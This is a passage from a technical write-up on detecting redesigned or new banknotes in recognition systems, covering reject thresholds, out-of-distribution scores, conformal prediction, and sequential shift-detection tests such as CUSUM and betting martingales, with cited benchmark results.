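Repeated attempts weaken the threshold further. Suppose the app announces a wrong value for a new note in 5% of photographs and stays silent for the rest. If the attempts are independent, a user who keeps trying until the app speaks has a 40% chance of hearing a wrong value within ten attempts. The chance is probably lower in practice, because successive photographs of the same note are similar. A developer should still measure errors per note as well as per photograph.

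### Distance and energy

Other scores can replace confidence in the same rule. Distance scores use the features that the network computes before its last layer. A common one, the Mahalanobis distance, compares an input's features $h(x)$ with the average features $\mu_c$ of each known class and takes the nearest class:

$$d(x) = \min_c\; (h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary within a class, so a difference counts for more in a direction where familiar inputs hardly vary. If two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 2, a difference of 1 adds 100 to the distance in the first feature and only 0.25 in the second. A simpler method, the nearest-neighbour score, measures how far the new input's features lie from the closest stored features of the training images. With either method, the system refuses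 an input whose distance is too large.

The energy score uses the overall level of the class scores $z_k$, which softmax discards:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy. The invented red 10, with scores of (1, 9, 2, 0), has an energy of about −9. An image with every score lower by 9 would get the same confidence but an energy of about 0, so the system could refuse it. But the energy also fails to flag the blue 10. Its scores of (2, 3, 9, 1) give an energy just below that of the red 10, so it looks slightly more familiar.

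Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such failures are inevitable. Low confidence means that the model is unsure which known class to choose, and a large distance means that the features are unusual, but neither is the same as the input being new. To show this for distance, they trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

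They also found that most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of unseen input and add noise to the distance. Using only the most relevant directions improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding those directions required examples of the unseen inputs. The best directions for one set of unseen images also made detection worse on others. A developer therefore can't assume that the features that would have detected the last banknote redesign will detect the next one.

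### An explicit "other" class

A developer can also add a class for everything that is not a known note, because softmax otherwise has no "none of these" answer.

Ali (2022), in *Banknote Recognition for Visually Impaired People (Case of Ethiopian note)*, trained a model for an Ethiopian phone app with six classes, one for each of the five denominations and one for objects that resemble the notes. Each class had about 350 images. The model reached 98.9% accuracy on the test images. Ali adds that the app worked well in live use, even with unknown objects, but gives no separate figures. The test objects came from the same collection as the training objects, so the accuracy does not show how the model would treat other kinds of objects.

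The experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues suggests that the choice of examples for an "other" class matters a great deal. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, since they resemble cups, but did much worse on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Similarly, an "other" class full of receipts and playing cards would probably catch more receipts, but a redesigned 20 would still look most like an existing 20. Foreign banknotes and altered images of existing notes would be better examples. The new design itself can't be included before its unveiling, because nobody outside the central bank can photograph it until then.

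A related method, outlier exposure, keeps the original classes but trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly across them when shown images from an outside set. Li, Lu and colleagues found that it improved detection on most of their tests of new classes. But it also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, where the correct class had not changed. For a redesigned note, the method could do more harm than good, because a classifier that would have read the new 20 correctly might now refuse or misread it.

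### Prediction sets and the assumption behind them

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, returns a set of possible classes instead of a single class. A worn note might produce the set {20, 50}. The method guarantees that the set contains the correct class with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. As *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains, the guarantee holds if the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

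In the most practical version, the developer trains the classifier and then sets aside $n$ further labelled images for calibration. Each gets a strangeness score $S_i$, for example one minus the probability that the classifier gave to its correct class. When a new image arrives, the system tries each class $y$ in turn, computes the score $S(y)$ that the image would have if $y$ were correct, and works out

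$$r(y) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration images with } S_i \ge S(y)}{n+1}$$

The set contains every class for which $r(y)$ exceeds the permitted error rate. With 99 calibration images and an error rate of 5%, a class stays in the set if five or more calibration images were at least as strange. If the new image is exchangeable with the others, its score for the correct class is equally likely to have any rank, so it falls among the strangest 5% no more than 5% of the time.

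A new design breaks this assumption because all the calibration images show old notes. For the blue 10, the class "20" has a strangeness of only about 0.004. If at least five of the 99 old notes were at least that strange, "20" stays in the set. The correct class, "10", has a strangeness of nearly 1 and almost certainly drops out. The set then contains only the wrong answer, with no sign of doubt.

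In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained networks on tissue slides from three of the five Camelyon17 hospitals. The prediction sets contained the correct class as often as guaranteed on new images from those three hospitals, but not on images from the other two. Changing only the proportions of the classes also broke the guarantee. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals restored it, but the owner of a banknote recogniser can't do this until they have labelled images of the new note.

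A threshold chosen to control the accuracy of accepted answers is a better way to refuse doubtful inputs than answering only when the set has one member. Mehrtens and colleagues show that the one-member rule is unsafe even without a shift. With two classes and a 90% guarantee, a system could give both classes for 90% of inputs and a single wrong class for the other 10%. The sets would contain the correct class 90% of the time, which meets the guarantee, but every one-member set would be wrong. Real systems do not behave this badly.

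A new denomination causes a simpler failure, because a set of known classes cannot contain an unknown one. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give an example in which half of all new inputs belong to unseen classes. Sets designed to contain the correct class 90% of the time then do so at most 50% of the time.

Their solution adds a "joker" to the set when the input may belong to an unseen class. But it assumes that unseen classes turn up at a steady rate, as new species do in a long wildlife survey. The method is closely related to a classical estimate of that rate, the share of past observations whose class appeared only once. Every class in the euro data appeared at least 291 times, so the estimate would be zero, even when a central bank had just issued a new denomination.

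### Results on inputs close to the known classes

Researchers call unseen inputs near if they resemble the known classes and far if they do not (Genç and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). A redesigned euro note is very near to the old one, while a cheque is fairly far from it.

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the benchmark whose setting is most like a cash machine's. Its 3.1 million images come from a prototype industrial sorting machine, which photographs small objects with a line camera as they fall past. The researchers trained classifiers on four groups of foods, such as 12 varieties of wheat, and tested 22 detection methods on other foods (near) and on objects such as glass and stones (far).

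They recommend setting each threshold so that 99% of known objects pass, because few factories can afford to throw away 5% of good products. Cash-machine operators are similarly limited in how many genuine notes they can reject. The table gives the share of unseen objects that also passed, averaged over the four groups and two types of network.

| Score | Near objects wrongly accepted | Far objects wrongly accepted |
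|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 87.8% | 82.5% |
| Energy | 78.7% | 69.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.3% | 58.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.5% | 57.9% |
| GRAM | 54.6% | 36.9% |

GRAM, the best of the 22, examines which features occur together at several layers of the network, but it still accepted more than half of the near objects. Some of its mistakes would surprise a person. In the almond task, it accepted 90.6% of wood pellets at a more lenient setting, which required it to accept only 95% of almonds.

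These rates are probably too pessimistic for banknotes. Natural products vary a lot, and the classifiers identified only 93% to 96% of known objects correctly, so a threshold has to be low to accept 99% of such objects. Printed notes are far more uniform, which is why Schulte and colleagues could set a threshold of 0.9986 and still accept more than 99% of them.

Aircraft are another useful comparison because two types can differ in only a few details. *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection* (Li, Huang and Guan, 2026) trained networks on 90 types of aircraft, withheld the remaining types and set each threshold so that 95% of known aircraft passed. The confidence threshold caught 71.2% of images of other things, such as cars and birds, but only 21.4% of the withheld aircraft. The energy threshold caught 83.0% and 20.3%, respectively. ViM, which combines features with class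 scores, caught every image of other things but only 7.3% of the withheld aircraft, compared with the 5% that refusing 5% of all images at random would have caught.

Training with outside images helped only a little. The researchers' own method combined with this training did best on withheld aircraft, catching 30.6% of them. The same combination caught 70.3% of withheld car models.

Models trained on both images and text have the same difficulty. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. The known data were small photographs in 100 classes, and the threshold accepted 95% of these photographs. At that threshold, the detector accepted 0.01% of handwritten digits but 60.1% of similar photographs of other objects.

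Near inputs are sometimes easier to detect than far ones, and the best score varies with the dataset. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), most methods did better on near inputs than on far ones. ViM did well on both kinds of plankton test but poorly on aircraft. Confidence was among the worst methods on near foods, but it beat energy and ViM on withheld aircraft. A developer therefore has to compare scores on banknotes rather than choose one from a published ranking.

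Refusing a note if either of two scores looks bad may catch more new notes, but if each score refuses 0.5% of genuine notes, the pair could refuse up to 1%. Li, Lu and colleagues found that adding a distance score to confidence helped some networks on one set of unseen images but gave no clear advantage on two others.

### Rehearsing with an earlier redesign

A developer can make this comparison with any currency that has two series in circulation. The developer trains a classifier without the newer version of one note, chooses a threshold using only the remaining notes, and then runs the withheld images through the system. Schulte and colleagues' data would have allowed this with the second-series 5, 10 or 20.

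Some developers can already find notes in circulation that their systems were not trained on. *Money Recognition for the Visually Impaired* (2025) describes a Sri Lankan phone system trained only on the 2010 series, although other series are also in circulation. Testing the system on photographs of those other notes would show whether it refuses them, reads them correctly or gives a wrong value.

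The developer should count these three outcomes separately. The benchmarks treat every accepted unseen input as an error, which is right for a new denomination but wrong for a redesign of an existing one. A classifier that read every new 20 as an old 20 would fail completely as a detector of new designs, yet its users would always hear the right value. The best threshold for a redesign minimises the total harm from wrong values and refusals, even if it accepts many new notes.

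If the rehearsal produces many wrong values at every threshold the operator can accept, a reject option will not be enough. The owner then has to update the classifier before the launch or check whole batches of inputs for the change, because a difference too small to justify rejecting a single note may still show up across many.

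## Testing whether the incoming data have changed

A reject option works on one note at a time, whereas a two-sample test compares a batch of recent inputs with stored reference data. The test calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, and raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a limit the operator has chosen. Nobody needs to know the correct answers to run the test.

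A batch of inputs can reveal a change that is hard to recognise in any single input. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a network on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another, where its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. The best of six scores for single images ranked a new photograph as more unusual than a familiar one only 77% of the time. One of the batch tests detected the change consistently from 16 photographs. But every photograph in those batches came from the new collection, whereas in the first weeks after a banknote launch nearly every note in a batch has the old design.

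### Setting up the comparison

The operator first needs reference data from a period when the system worked. Images recorded in normal service, including those of refused notes, are better for this than the training images. A model is usually more confident about images it has trained on, so even ordinary notes would look like a change when compared with them. If a machine keeps images only of the notes it accepts, and it refuses most of the new ones, its records will contain little evidence of the change.

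Next, the operator decides what to compare. Raw inputs, such as a note's length or its brightness in infrared light, contain the most information, but a photograph has thousands of pixel values that vary for unimportant reasons. The model's outputs are few and relate directly to its task, but a test on them will miss any change that doesn't affect them. Features from inside the network are a compromise between the two.

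The operator then picks a test and a window, which is the number of recent inputs in each comparison. A larger window can reveal a smaller change but takes longer to fill. Finally, the operator sets the false-alarm rate. Researchers often use 5%, at which a daily test raises a false alarm about every three weeks.

### How many notes it takes

Suppose a classifier normally gives 1% of notes a confidence below 0.99, and gives 40% of redesigned notes such a low confidence. If 2% of the notes arriving are new, the overall rate of low confidence becomes

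$$0.98 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 40\% = 1.78\%$$

The operator wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, counting only increases, and a 90% chance of detecting the change. If $p_0$ is the normal rate and $p_1$ the new one, the number of notes needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{3.09\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.28\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where 3.09 and 1.28 are the values from the normal distribution for 0.1% and 90%.

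| Share of new notes | Rate of low confidence | Notes needed | One machine, 100 notes a day | 1,000 machines together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.78% | About 3,700 | 37 days | About an hour |
| 20% | 8.8% | About 75 | Less than a day | About a minute |

The formula slightly underestimates how many notes are needed when events are rare. For the 20% share, an exact calculation gives an 80% chance of detection with 75 notes and 90% with about 105. The contrast between the rows remains because the number needed depends on the square of the difference in rates.

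Pooling data from all the machines makes detection much faster, but only if the change affects them all. If the new notes have reached just ten of the 1,000 machines and make up 20% of the notes there, they make up only 0.2% of the pooled data. An operator should therefore test both the whole network and smaller groups, such as the machines in one city.

If the model misreads new notes as confidently as it reads old ones, the rate of low confidence stays at 1%, and that rate cannot reveal the change, however many notes are checked. The invented blue 10, which the classifier reads as a 20, is an example. Comparing the shares of predicted denominations could reveal the change. Suppose 10s and 20s each make up 30% of notes, and 2% of all notes are new 10s that the machine reads as 20s. The apparent share of 20s then rises to 32%, which takes about 10,000 notes to detect with the same error rates.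 But an ordinary holiday season could produce a rise of the same size.

For a more specific test, the operator can use the raw inputs, taking only the notes that the machine read as 20s and comparing their length, infrared pattern or numeral with those of earlier 20s. A new 10 would probably differ from a real 20 in at least one of these features, even if the classifier does not use that feature.

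### Comparing one number at a time

Counting notes below 0.99 works only if someone has guessed where the change will appear. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no such guess. For every value $z$, it takes the share of reference values at or below $z$, written $F_p(z)$, and the same share for the new data, $F_q(z)$. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$Z = \sup_z \left|F_p(z) - F_q(z)\right|$$

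In the example where new notes make up 20% of the incoming data, 1% of the earlier confidences and 8.8% of the incoming ones are below 0.99, a gap of 7.8 percentage points at that value.

Because this test is general, it needs more notes than the simple count. With a very large reference set and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the gap must exceed about $1.95/\sqrt{m}$ to raise an alarm, where $m$ is the number of new notes. If the gap is widest at 0.99, the test needs about 620 notes for the 20% share and about 62,000 for the 2% share, compared with 75 and 3,700 for the simple count. An operator who has a good idea of what will change should test for that specific change and also run a general test to catch unexpected ones.

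The KS test also assumes that the values are independent, but measurements of banknotes often are not, since a shopkeeper may deposit fifty crisp notes from one bundle. Sampling one note from each deposit reduces this dependence.

The test handles only one number per input, but a classifier with 40 classes outputs 40 probabilities. The usual solution is to test each probability separately and apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5%, at least one of the 40 p-values must fall below 0.125% to raise an alarm. The correction keeps the overall rate within the limit however the tests depend on each other, but it is too strict when they overlap. With two classes, for example, the probabilities always add up to one, so the two tests are the same and the correction halves the false-alarm rate unnecessarily.

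### Comparing many numbers at once

Some changes appear only in combinations of measurements. Blue notes and notes with the numeral "10" may both be common, while blue notes with the numeral "10" are new. Separate tests of colour and numeral could miss this.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs by their similarity. A function called a kernel gives every pair of inputs a similarity between 0 and 1, and a common choice is

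$$\kappa(x, x') = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. The statistic is then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{\kappa}_{\text{old, old}} + \overline{\kappa}_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,\overline{\kappa}_{\text{old, new}}$$

in which each bar stands for an average over pairs. If old inputs have an average similarity of 0.60 to each other, new inputs 0.62 to each other, and old inputs 0.58 to new ones, the result is 0.06. To judge whether 0.06 is large, the operator shuffles the labels "old" and "new" at random many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result above 0.06, the p-value is below 5%.

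MMD assumes that inputs within each set are independent, and how well it detects a change depends on the kernel. If the kernel treats two notes as similar even when their numerals differ, the test will hardly react to a new numeral. The test compares inputs in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so large windows take a lot of computation.

A domain classifier is a second model that learns the differences between old and new data. The operator trains it on half of each set and tests it on the other halves. If nothing has changed, it can only guess, and the number of right answers among $N$ test inputs follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.5. With 200 test inputs, half of them new, 113 or more right answers would give a p-value below 5%. The classifier can also pick out the inputs it most confidently labels as new for a person to check.

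A domain classifier's accuracy is a poor measure when new notes are rare. If 2% of the recent notes have a new design, even a classifier that recognises the design perfectly must guess on every other note and will be right only 51% of the time. Telling 51% from 50% takes about 48,000 test inputs at the error rates in the example above. A person looking at the few images the classifier picks out could easily see the change after far fewer inputs.

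### Black box shift detection

The model already in use can reduce each image to a few numbers. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a model that finds pneumonia in 0.1% of chest X-rays for months and then, one week in January, in 5%. Since the model is the same, the X-rays must have changed. The paper's method, black box shift detection, applies a two-sample test to the model's predictions. It is called "black box" because the tester needs only the model's outputs.

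Write $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class and $y$ for the correct one. If each class looks the same as before, the model makes the same mistakes on each class as before, and the new predictions follow

$$q(\hat{y}) = \sum_y p(\hat{y} \mid y)\, q(y)$$

Suppose a machine misreads 2% of 20s as 50s and 5% of 50s as 20s, and reads the rest correctly. If 70% of the notes are 20s, it will report 70.1% as 20s. If the true share drops to 50%, it will report 51.5%. The reported share is slightly wrong in both cases, but it changes whenever the true share changes.

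Lipton and colleagues proved that, under three assumptions, the class proportions are unchanged if and only if the proportions of the model's predictions are unchanged. Each class must look the same as before (label shift), the new data must contain no class absent from training, and the confusion matrix, which tabulates the model's predictions against the true classes, must be invertible. A model that labelled 60% of the notes of every denomination as 20s would fail the last condition, because that percentage would stay the same however the mix of notes changed.

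A redesign breaks the first assumption and a new denomination breaks the second. Even then, a real difference in the outputs always means that the inputs have changed in some way, because the same model applied to the same distribution of inputs must produce the same distribution of outputs. Without the assumptions, however, the absence of a difference, and so of an alarm, does not show that the inputs are unchanged.

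### Which combination works best

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including adding noise to the images, rotating, moving and enlarging them, altering them to mislead the network, and removing examples of one class. Each change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and repeated the experiments on five random divisions of the data. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected.

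| What they compared | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | KS with Bonferroni | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | KS with Bonferroni | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained network | MMD | 43% | 61% | Not tested |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | Not tested |
| Predicted classes | Chi-squared (compares counts) | 22% | 46% | 57% |
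| Old or new, from a domain classifier | Binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Black box shift detection with the full set of class probabilities did best, even though most of the shifts broke its assumptions. Keeping only the predicted class discarded a lot of useful information. The method is convenient for operators because any existing classifier already produces the probabilities.

The results were worse when few images had changed. With 100 images, the best combination detected 64% of shifts that affected every image, but only 25% of those that affected a tenth of them. With 10,000 images, it still detected only 66% of the shifts that affected a tenth. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers in such cases. Detecting a shift is even harder in the early weeks of a banknote launch, when perhaps 2% of images show the new design.

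They also found a shift between MNIST's official training and test images, although the split is supposed to be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The p-value for the sixes was $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, yet the difference did not harm the classifier. A tiny p-value is strong evidence of a change, but the change may be very small.

Later work on other data reversed the ranking. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, used 21 tabular datasets, such as customer records, and ten types of simulated shift. With 1,000 records, KS tests on the raw columns were 69% accurate, a domain classifier 66% and tests on the class probabilities 54%. Tests on the probabilities did better when only the class proportions had changed. When they removed part of the most common class, tests on the probabilities detected 23%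 of shifts and tests on the columns 11%. When they instead kept only the members of that class that resembled the rarest class, tests on the probabilities detected 44% of shifts and tests on the columns 100%.

The difference probably arises because one column of a table, such as a person's age, means something by itself, while a single pixel means very little. A banknote validator's measurements of length, thickness and infrared brightness are more like columns, so its operator should test them directly. The developer of a phone app, which has only photographs, would do better to start by testing the class probabilities.

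Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt got the best results, 75% with 1,000 records, by testing both the columns and the probabilities. They also replaced the Bonferroni limit with one measured on the reference data. They split these data randomly in half 100 times, ran the test on each pair of halves, and set the limit at the value that 5% of the p-values fell below. For datasets with two classes, the average limit was 0.089 instead of 0.025, so the standard correction had made the test much less sensitive than it needed to be. An operator can measure the limit once and keep using it.

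Almansour and Tonguz tested two ready-made monitoring libraries and found that a given method's detection rate varied with the network and the new data, and that some methods that worked with 64 images did poorly with 16. The best way to check a library is to mix a few hundred images of an earlier redesign into ordinary data, in realistic proportions, and count how many images of the redesigned notes it takes to set off the alarm.

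### Discounting expected changes

An operator who tests the overall data will get alarms about expected changes. Suppose a machine has low confidence in 0.5% of 20s and 3% of 50s. When the share of 50s rises from 10% to 30% before a holiday, the overall rate rises from 0.75% to 1.25%, although the machine treats each note as before. Making the test less sensitive would stop these alarms but also hide real problems.

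Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, propose a test that allows for such changes. Their example is a wildlife camera. Its reference data cover day and night, so a batch of night photographs full of owls differs from the reference set as a whole, but nobody wants an alarm every evening. Owls in a daytime batch would be worth knowing about. The operator names a context $c$, such as the time of day, and the test then checks whether

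$$P_{\text{old}}(x \mid c) = P_{\text{new}}(x \mid c)$$

for the contexts that occur in the new data.

The calculation is a weighted form of MMD. It sets aside some of the new inputs, typically a quarter, and uses only their contexts. For each of these contexts, it compares old and new inputs that have a similar context, giving the others almost no weight, and then averages the results. When it shuffles the labels "old" and "new", it makes "new" more likely for contexts that are common in the new data, instead of assigning the labels purely at random. This keeps the expected change in context in every shuffle.

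In the researchers' simulations, even a slight narrowing of the range of contexts made ordinary two-sample tests raise far too many false alarms, while their method kept false alarms at the chosen rate. They also tried the method on photographs in six broad categories, using the model's predictions as the context. It did not raise excess false alarms, whatever mix of categories the new batches contained. It detected changes to the images within one or two categories more often than ordinary MMD did, and the two did equally well when three or more categories had changed.

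For banknotes, the predicted denomination is a natural context, and there are few enough denominations that an operator can run a separate test for each. This removes the effect of the holiday mix, but it also removes one clue to the blue 10, the rise in the number of notes read as 20s. The test can then detect the misread notes only if they differ from real 20s in the features or measurements it compares. An operator could also keep a separate, less sensitive check that compares the proportions of denominations with those from the same month of the previous year.

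### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

The false-alarm rate of an ordinary test applies to one comparison. A test with a 5% rate that runs every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. At a 0.1% rate, the chance over a year is still 31%. An operator that tests 1,000 machines separately every day at 0.1% will get about one false alarm a day, and its staff may soon stop reading the alarms.

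Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with census records in which nothing had changed. The worst results came from the population stability index, a measure that banks use to check credit scores. It sorts values into bins, ten in this case, and adds up the differences between the old shares $p_i$ and the new shares $q_i$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

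By convention, an index above 0.2 triggers an alarm. With 50 records a day, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 100 records it did so on 29 days, and with 200 on between one and two days. These false alarms occurred because the limit doesn't change with the number of records. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an index of about 0.18 on average for a single column, and each of the 14 columns was another chance to exceed the limit.

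On average, KS tests raised an alarm on less than one day every two months. They detected a large simulated shift in people's ages on up to 90% of days. MMD with standard settings hardly ever detected it, probably because one changed column had little effect on its overall similarity measure. Singh recommends the Bonferroni correction where false alarms are the main concern, but the paper's detailed false-alarm counts are the same with and without it.

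Dividing the false-alarm rate by the number of days would control the total, but it makes each test less sensitive, and the operator has to decide in advance how long to monitor. A slight excess of doubtful notes on each of ten days would also raise no alarm if no single day reached the limit. Sequential methods instead add up the evidence over time.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954. It keeps a running total that rises with each observation typical of the change and falls with each ordinary one, but never drops below zero:

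$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{q(x_t)}{p(x_t)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the observation before the change and $q$ is its probability afterwards. In the example with a 20% share of new notes, the proportion of low-confidence notes rises from 1% to 8.8%. Each low-confidence note therefore adds $\ln(0.088/0.01) \approx 2.17$ to the total, and each other note subtracts about 0.08.

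With an alarm limit of $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, the average time to a false alarm is at least 10,000 notes, or 100 days at one machine. Starting from zero, the total reaches this limit if five doubtful notes arrive with no more than 20 ordinary ones between the first and the last. When new notes make up 20% of the notes arriving, the alarm comes after about 80 notes on average.

To use a CUSUM, the operator has to specify the expected change in advance. If redesigned notes make up 2% of the incoming notes, the statistic of a CUSUM designed for a 20% share falls by an average of 0.04 per note, so it keeps returning to zero and may take a very long time to raise an alarm. A CUSUM designed for a 2% share would need about 3,700 notes on average to raise one. Running both covers a gradual launch fairly well but causes more false alarms.

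### Betting that something has changed

A conformal test martingale does not need a description of the change. As in conformal prediction, each new input gets a strangeness score, and its p-value comes from the share of reference scores that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that they are not. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the wealth after each input by

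$$1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. The gambler chooses it before seeing the input.

With a bet of −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If nothing has changed, the average factor is exactly 1 whatever the bet, so the gambler cannot expect to get richer. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the wealth will ever reach a level $c$:

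$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

If the alarm is raised when wealth reaches 1,000, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 0.1%, even if monitoring never stops. Nineteen notes in a row with a p-value of 0.05 would bring wealth to that level. If only 2% of notes have that p-value, reaching it takes about 14,000 notes even with the best constant bet, which is much smaller.

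This guarantee is stronger than that of CUSUM, which will eventually raise a false alarm. But Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that any method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm must become slower to detect a change the longer it has been running. In a network of cash machines, someone can check an alarm in an hour by looking at a few images, so it is reasonable to accept an occasional false alarm in exchange for faster detection. The stronger guarantee suits cases where an alarm would shut something down.

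The classical version of the method adds each new input to the reference data. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that after a change, the reference set gradually fills with changed inputs, and later ones stop looking unusual. If the change is present from the start, the method may never detect it, because all the data look alike. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tested a shift that reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. Even when monitoring started shortly before the shift, only a small fraction of runs detected it.

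Keeping the reference data fixed solves this problem, but a fixed sample of 1,000 notes never matches the true distribution exactly, so a gambler could profit from the mismatch even if nothing had changed. Some recent methods therefore deduct a small amount from the gambler's wealth at every bet to cover the possible error. These deductions add up over a long period without change, and after a change the gambler must first win back the losses.

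Liu and colleagues avoid most of these losses by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler holds their share in cash until then, so one always starts betting just after the change, with no losses to recover. They tested this on photographs, using 1,000 reference images and a model's uncertainty as the score. After 8,000 normal images, they switched to badly distorted ones. Their method typically raised the alarm after 51 distorted images, compared with 245 for the earlier method with a tax.

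All these methods rely on a score that someone chose in advance, and confidence would again miss the blue 10. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the gambler keep changing the score. At each step, the gambler uses past inputs to propose a function $f$ that should be larger after the suspected change, and the return on the next bet is

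$$r_t = f(x_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(z_i)$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the reference data. If blue notes with the numeral "10" begin to accumulate, the gambler can learn to bet on exactly that combination. The gambler must not use the reference data to choose $f$, or the comparison would no longer be fair. The guarantee, an average time to a false alarm like that of CUSUM, is exact only as the reference set grows without limit, but in the experiments 30 reference examples were enough. On three real sets of text or images, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same rate of false alarms.

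WATCH, a method from Prinster and colleagues, is meant to ignore mild changes in the inputs. When a separate martingale detects that the inputs have changed, WATCH starts giving more weight to reference examples that resemble the new data. After a mild change, the weighted reference data match the new data and the wealth stays low. Reweighting cannot make old notes match a redesigned one, so a redesign should make the wealth grow until the alarm sounds.

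The researchers tested WATCH on three datasets in which the correct answers for given inputs had changed. WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 examples. With the same limit on false alarms, a method that directly tracked how often prediction sets missed the correct answer took 537, 603 and 803. Early versions of the paper left out an assumption that the general theory needs, but the correction does not affect these experiments.

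These results depend on having the correct answer soon after each prediction, because WATCH scores an example by how far the prediction was from that answer. The correct answer isn't available when a cash machine accepts a note, so its operator could use only the part of WATCH that monitors the inputs.

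## Finding out whether accuracy has fallen

After an alarm from a shift test, an operator knows that the inputs have changed but not whether the classifier now makes more mistakes. Measuring accuracy directly requires someone to supply the correct answers. Several methods estimate accuracy without them. These methods work well for some kinds of change, but each depends on an assumption that a redesigned banknote can break.

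### Harmful and harmless shifts

How different new inputs look is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits that had been blurred, crossed with a zigzag line, or moved within the image. A person would probably find the moved digits easiest to read, but moving the digits was the only change that consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10 percentage points the researchers had chosen to tolerate.

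A shift can improve accuracy. If a machine misreads 50s more often than other notes and fewer 50s arrive, its error rate falls, even though a test on the mix of denominations would raise an alarm.

A harmful shift can also be small. Suppose a classifier reads 99.5% of notes correctly, and then misreads every note of a new design that makes up 2% of the notes it receives. Its overall accuracy falls by only two points, to about 97.5%.

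### Why unlabelled data are not enough

A hypothetical validator measures only the size and colour of a note, and a new blue note makes up 2% of its input. It classifies the new note as a 20 with a confidence of 0.996. The validator's accuracy is still 99.5% if the central bank has redesigned the 20, but it has fallen to 97.5% if the bank has redesigned the 10. The sensor readings and the classifier's outputs are identical in both cases.

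Any method that uses only the old labelled data, the new unlabelled data and the model must give the same estimate in both worlds. True accuracy differs by two points between them, so the estimate is wrong by at least one point in one of them. More data would not help, because the two worlds would still produce the same readings.

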